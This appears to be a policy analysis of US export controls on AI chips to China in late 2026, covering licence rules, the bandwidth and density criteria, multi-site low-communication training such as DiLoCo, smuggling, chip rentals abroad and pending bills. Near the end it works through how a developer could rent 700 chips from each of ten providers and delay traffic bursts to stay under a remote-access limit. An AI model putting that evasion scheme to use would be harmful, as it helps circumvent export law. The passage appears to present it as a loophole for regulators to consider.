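US export controls still limit how much computing power China has, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a large run needs. The method would let an owner with ten equal sites make its largest training run about six times bigger, but not train more models in total or serve more users. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries when they couldn't buy them. The US government restricted such rentals in November 2026, although a company that splits its run across chips rented from many providers might stay below the new limit.

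### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether a chip needs an export licence mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

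Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to send such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). NVIDIA's H200, which computes as fast as an H100, meets both conditions, but the newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at 36,000. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS still normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned sites in other countries.

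Few H200s had reached China by the autumn. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news digest, reports that by 11 May BIS had licensed 879,868 of the 3.4 million NVIDIA and AMD chips requested. Two months later, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US-licensed allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of it had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

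Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

For much of the year, the tighter limit on H200s was therefore Beijing's own policy of restricting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. At the useful speed assumed earlier for H100s, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is ten times what DeepSeek-V3 needed but only a fourteenth of Grok 4's training compute. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be enough for about four simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4.

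### The bandwidth criterion

The original controls of October 2022 applied only to chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. This made sense if training always needed fast links. NVIDIA responded by selling the H800 in China, which had the H100's computing speed but slower links. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and largely overcame the slower links through ordinary engineering, without any low-communication method.

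In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls. The new rule dropped the bandwidth criterion and added one for performance density, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as a response to workarounds. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip now falls into the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

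Suppose a manufacturer designs a 500-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,000 to stay under the first limit. Its density is 8, so the restriction still applies. To escape it, the manufacturer would have to spread the same performance over more than 676 square millimetres, which makes the chip more expensive. Squire Patton Boggs (2023), another law firm, explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from acquiring a larger number of smaller chips instead. That concern resembles the one about low-communication training, since both involve replacing a few strong units with many weak ones.

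Low-communication methods would have weakened the old criterion further, but only for some of the traffic. Based on simulations by Charles and colleagues, a bandwidth limit would have to be about 190 times stricter to halve the speed of DiLoCo than to halve that of data parallelism.

DiLoCo does not reduce the traffic between chips that share a replica. A single H100 has enough memory to train a model with up to about 5 billion parameters, but larger models need several chips per replica. A strict limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth would therefore still have slowed the training of large models. Pipeline parallelism with compressed activations is meant to reduce this traffic, but researchers disagree about how much the compression harms the model.

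Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside servers, and on the bandwidth and latency of GPU memory. This would target the communication that scattered training can't easily avoid. The January 2026 rule does part of this by limiting memory bandwidth, but it only requires exporters to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth.

### Ten sites with 10,000 chips each

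Take an owner with 100,000 equal chips, divided evenly among ten distant sites with slow connections between them. With ordinary data parallelism, only the 10,000 chips at one site can work on the same model. DiLoCo lets all ten sites train it together, with one replica at each site. The gain depends on how much model quality suffers from using several replicas:

- Penalty for ten replicas, by Epoch AI's extrapolation: 10^0.195 ≈ 1.6 times the compute for equal quality.
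- Equivalent size of the combined run: 100,000 ÷ 1.57 ≈ 64,000 chips at one site.
- Growth of the largest run: 64,000 ÷ 10,000 = 6.4 times.

The largest run the owner could complete in 100 days would grow from 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the equivalent of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted gives a slightly larger penalty, which would reduce the combined run to the equivalent of about 58,000 chips.

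The owner still has 100,000 chips. It could already train ten separate models at once, each on 10,000 chips. If it uses every site for one large model, it can't train anything else during those 100 days and has no chips left to serve users. The combined run also wastes the equivalent of 36,000 chips. A company that needs most of its chips for its customers would get much less than a 6.4-fold gain.

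Low-communication training therefore considerably weakens export controls as a way to stop anyone in China from training one very large model. In this example, the owner's largest possible run rises above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP without any additional chips. The technique has almost no effect on how well the controls limit the number of models China can train and how widely it can use them.

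The example also assumes that the owner can't get fast links. With fast links, ordinary data parallelism would let all 100,000 chips work together with no loss of quality, and the largest run would grow tenfold. A large Chinese company with several sites inside the country could probably get them, since fibre is cheap compared with data centres. DiLoCo therefore matters more where the owner doesn't control the connections or has to train before new fibre is ready.

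### Scattered and concentrated hardware

The benefit depends mainly on how scattered the chips are. By the same power law, an owner with M equal sites can increase its largest run by a factor of M^0.805, because the number of chips rises M-fold and the penalty takes back M^0.195. The table applies this to different ways of dividing 100,000 chips:

| Sites | Largest run before | Largest run with DiLoCo | Gain |
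| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One with 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Two with 50,000 each | 50,000 | 87,000 | 1.7× |
| Ten with 10,000 each | 10,000 | 64,000 | 6.4× |
| One hundred with 1,000 each | 1,000 | 41,000 | 41× |

The gain in the last row is probably far too high for current methods. With AdamW and 96 replicas, the penalty for small models was roughly 10 rather than 2.5, which would cut the gain to about 10 times. That would still be a larger relative gain than an owner with ten sites gets.

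Small additions are worth little to an owner whose hardware is already concentrated. If 90,000 of the chips are at one site, adding a second site with 10,000 increases the number of chips by 11%, but going from one replica to two reduces efficiency by about 14%. The owner would do better to train at the main site alone and use the other for something else.

Research on low-communication training most helps actors with scattered hardware, while US companies build the largest sites. To match a run on the 700,000 H100-equivalents at the largest site, an actor with sites of 10,000 H100s each would need about 2 million H100s across almost 200 sites, assuming the power law holds for that many replicas. The actor would not need a giant data centre, but it would need nearly three times as many chips.

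This supports Kryś and colleagues' argument for keeping export controls, which is that a company or country with more computing power keeps an advantage. They also point out that fast memory often accounts for nearly half the price of the most advanced chips. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory a replica needs, and US rules control this kind of memory separately, in category 3A090.c.

### Smuggled, older and mixed chips

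The first argument against relying on the controls is that some chips are smuggled past them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling as large enough to undermine the controls. A smuggler may be able to deliver a few thousand chips to each of several buyers, but not 100,000 to one building. When large training runs needed a single site, these scattered lots could train many small models but could not help train the largest one.

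In the ten-site example, an eleventh site with another 10,000 chips would raise the combined run from the equivalent of about 64,000 chips at a single large site to about 69,000. The new chips would add about half as much computing power as they would at a single large site. That gain may still justify the trouble of smuggling them, and it makes enforcement against small shipments more important than before.

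Chinese companies also have to combine American chips with domestic ones. Decoupled DiLoCo suits this because each group of chips can run at its own speed. Suppose a company has 10,000 H200s and 20,000 domestic chips that are half as fast. If each group trains one replica, together they do as much arithmetic as 20,000 H200s. After the efficiency penalty for training two replicas, the largest run is equivalent to one on about 17,500 H200s, or 1.75 times what the H200s could do alone.

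That estimate is optimistic about the software. Google has combined two generations of chips in one run, but it designed both and their speeds were similar. A company using chips from two makers must also write and debug its training program for each. Comparing a multi-site run on NVIDIA and Chinese chips to an NVIDIA-only run of equal compute would show how much of the gain is real.

Reinforcement learning could make older chips useful without any of this, because most of the machines only generate attempts at problems. A company could put domestic or older chips on that work and keep its best ones for updating the model. It would still need enough chips overall, but fewer would have to be ones that US rules restrict.

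### DiLoCoX

China Mobile, a state-owned company and China's largest mobile operator, helped develop the scattered-training technology behind DiLoCoX-107B, according to 0G Labs. The paper *DiLoCoX* (2025) claims a 357-fold increase in training speed on a 1 Gbps network, with negligible harm to the result.

The 357-fold increase makes sense only relative to conventional training over the same slow network, since no method could make training over a 1 Gbps link 357 times faster than training in a data centre. Sending and receiving a 32-bit gradient for 107 billion parameters at 1 Gbps takes about 1.9 hours. Dividing that by 357 gives 19 seconds, close to the 20 seconds that DeepSeek's cluster took per update. The claim is therefore plausible, at least for communication time.

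A speed-up shows how quickly a model can train but not how long it did, and a test of training speed takes only a few hours. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Charles and colleagues used in their experiments, a 107-billion-parameter model would train on about 2.1 trillion tokens. That would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40 days on 1,000 H100s. If the model had trained for that long, it would have used nearly three times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

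The DiLoCoX result matters for export controls mainly because of its 1 Gbps link. Many businesses can rent such a line, so a Chinese company with chips in several provinces would not need special fibre to combine them. But the result does not show where the company would get those chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could get around the controls more easily by renting advanced chips in a foreign data centre with fast links than by training on scattered hardware. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served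 Chinese customers.

BIS restricted these rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s or five racks of 72 B200s. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries.

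The restriction covers chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Data centres that were serving these customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the restriction also covers a customer that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

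Low-communication training matters here because BIS counts chips by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough for facilities to count as linked. Counting them together fixes a weakness in Executive Order 14110, whose cluster threshold applied only to machines in a single data centre.

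But the definition fits a cloud company with several sites better than a customer who rents from several companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and connects them with DiLoCo:

- Chips: 10 × 700 = 7,000 H100s.
- Compute in 100 days: 7,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Equivalent at a single site, after the penalty: 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.57 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
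- Rent at $3 per chip-hour: about $50 million.

The run would be nearly five times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. BIS could argue that the run links the sites, since they share a workload and regularly copy the same weights. To enforce that, it would have to show that the providers or their suppliers knew of this link. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the link exists. Each provider would see one customer with 700 chips and occasional bursts of traffic. Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could delay these bursts to hide the pattern.

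The new rule may therefore encourage scattered training. It gives a developer that could previously rent 7,000 chips in one building a reason to accept the penalty for using ten replicas. Scattering training becomes impractical at the frontier. Matching Grok 4 would take more than 190 sites with 758 H100s each, not counting any penalty for using so many replicas.

Other parts of the rule make splitting harder. According to National Law Review, chip suppliers must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Ten providers would have ten records leading to the same owner, and BIS could compare the records. BIS also reads a rule from 2023 as covering any data centre whose main user is a Chinese company, so the 700 chips would have to be a minority of each site's capacity.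 A larger gap is that the rule's text doesn't cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

BIS may also have to defend its authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited many of these rentals, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures without specifying them.

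### Bills on remote access and chip location

Congress may soon put some of these restrictions into law. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and includes measures against remote access. The Match Act would restrict the equipment China needs to make its own chips, which would limit the supply of domestic chips for mixed runs.

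The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where exported chips are. This would help against scattered training on smuggled hardware, since a reliable location check works as well for 500 chips as for 50,000. It would do little about the ten rented sites, because the chips there are where their owners said they would be.

The checks could also be weaker than the bill's name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. NVIDIA has meanwhile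 announced that it will require foreign companies renting out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits.
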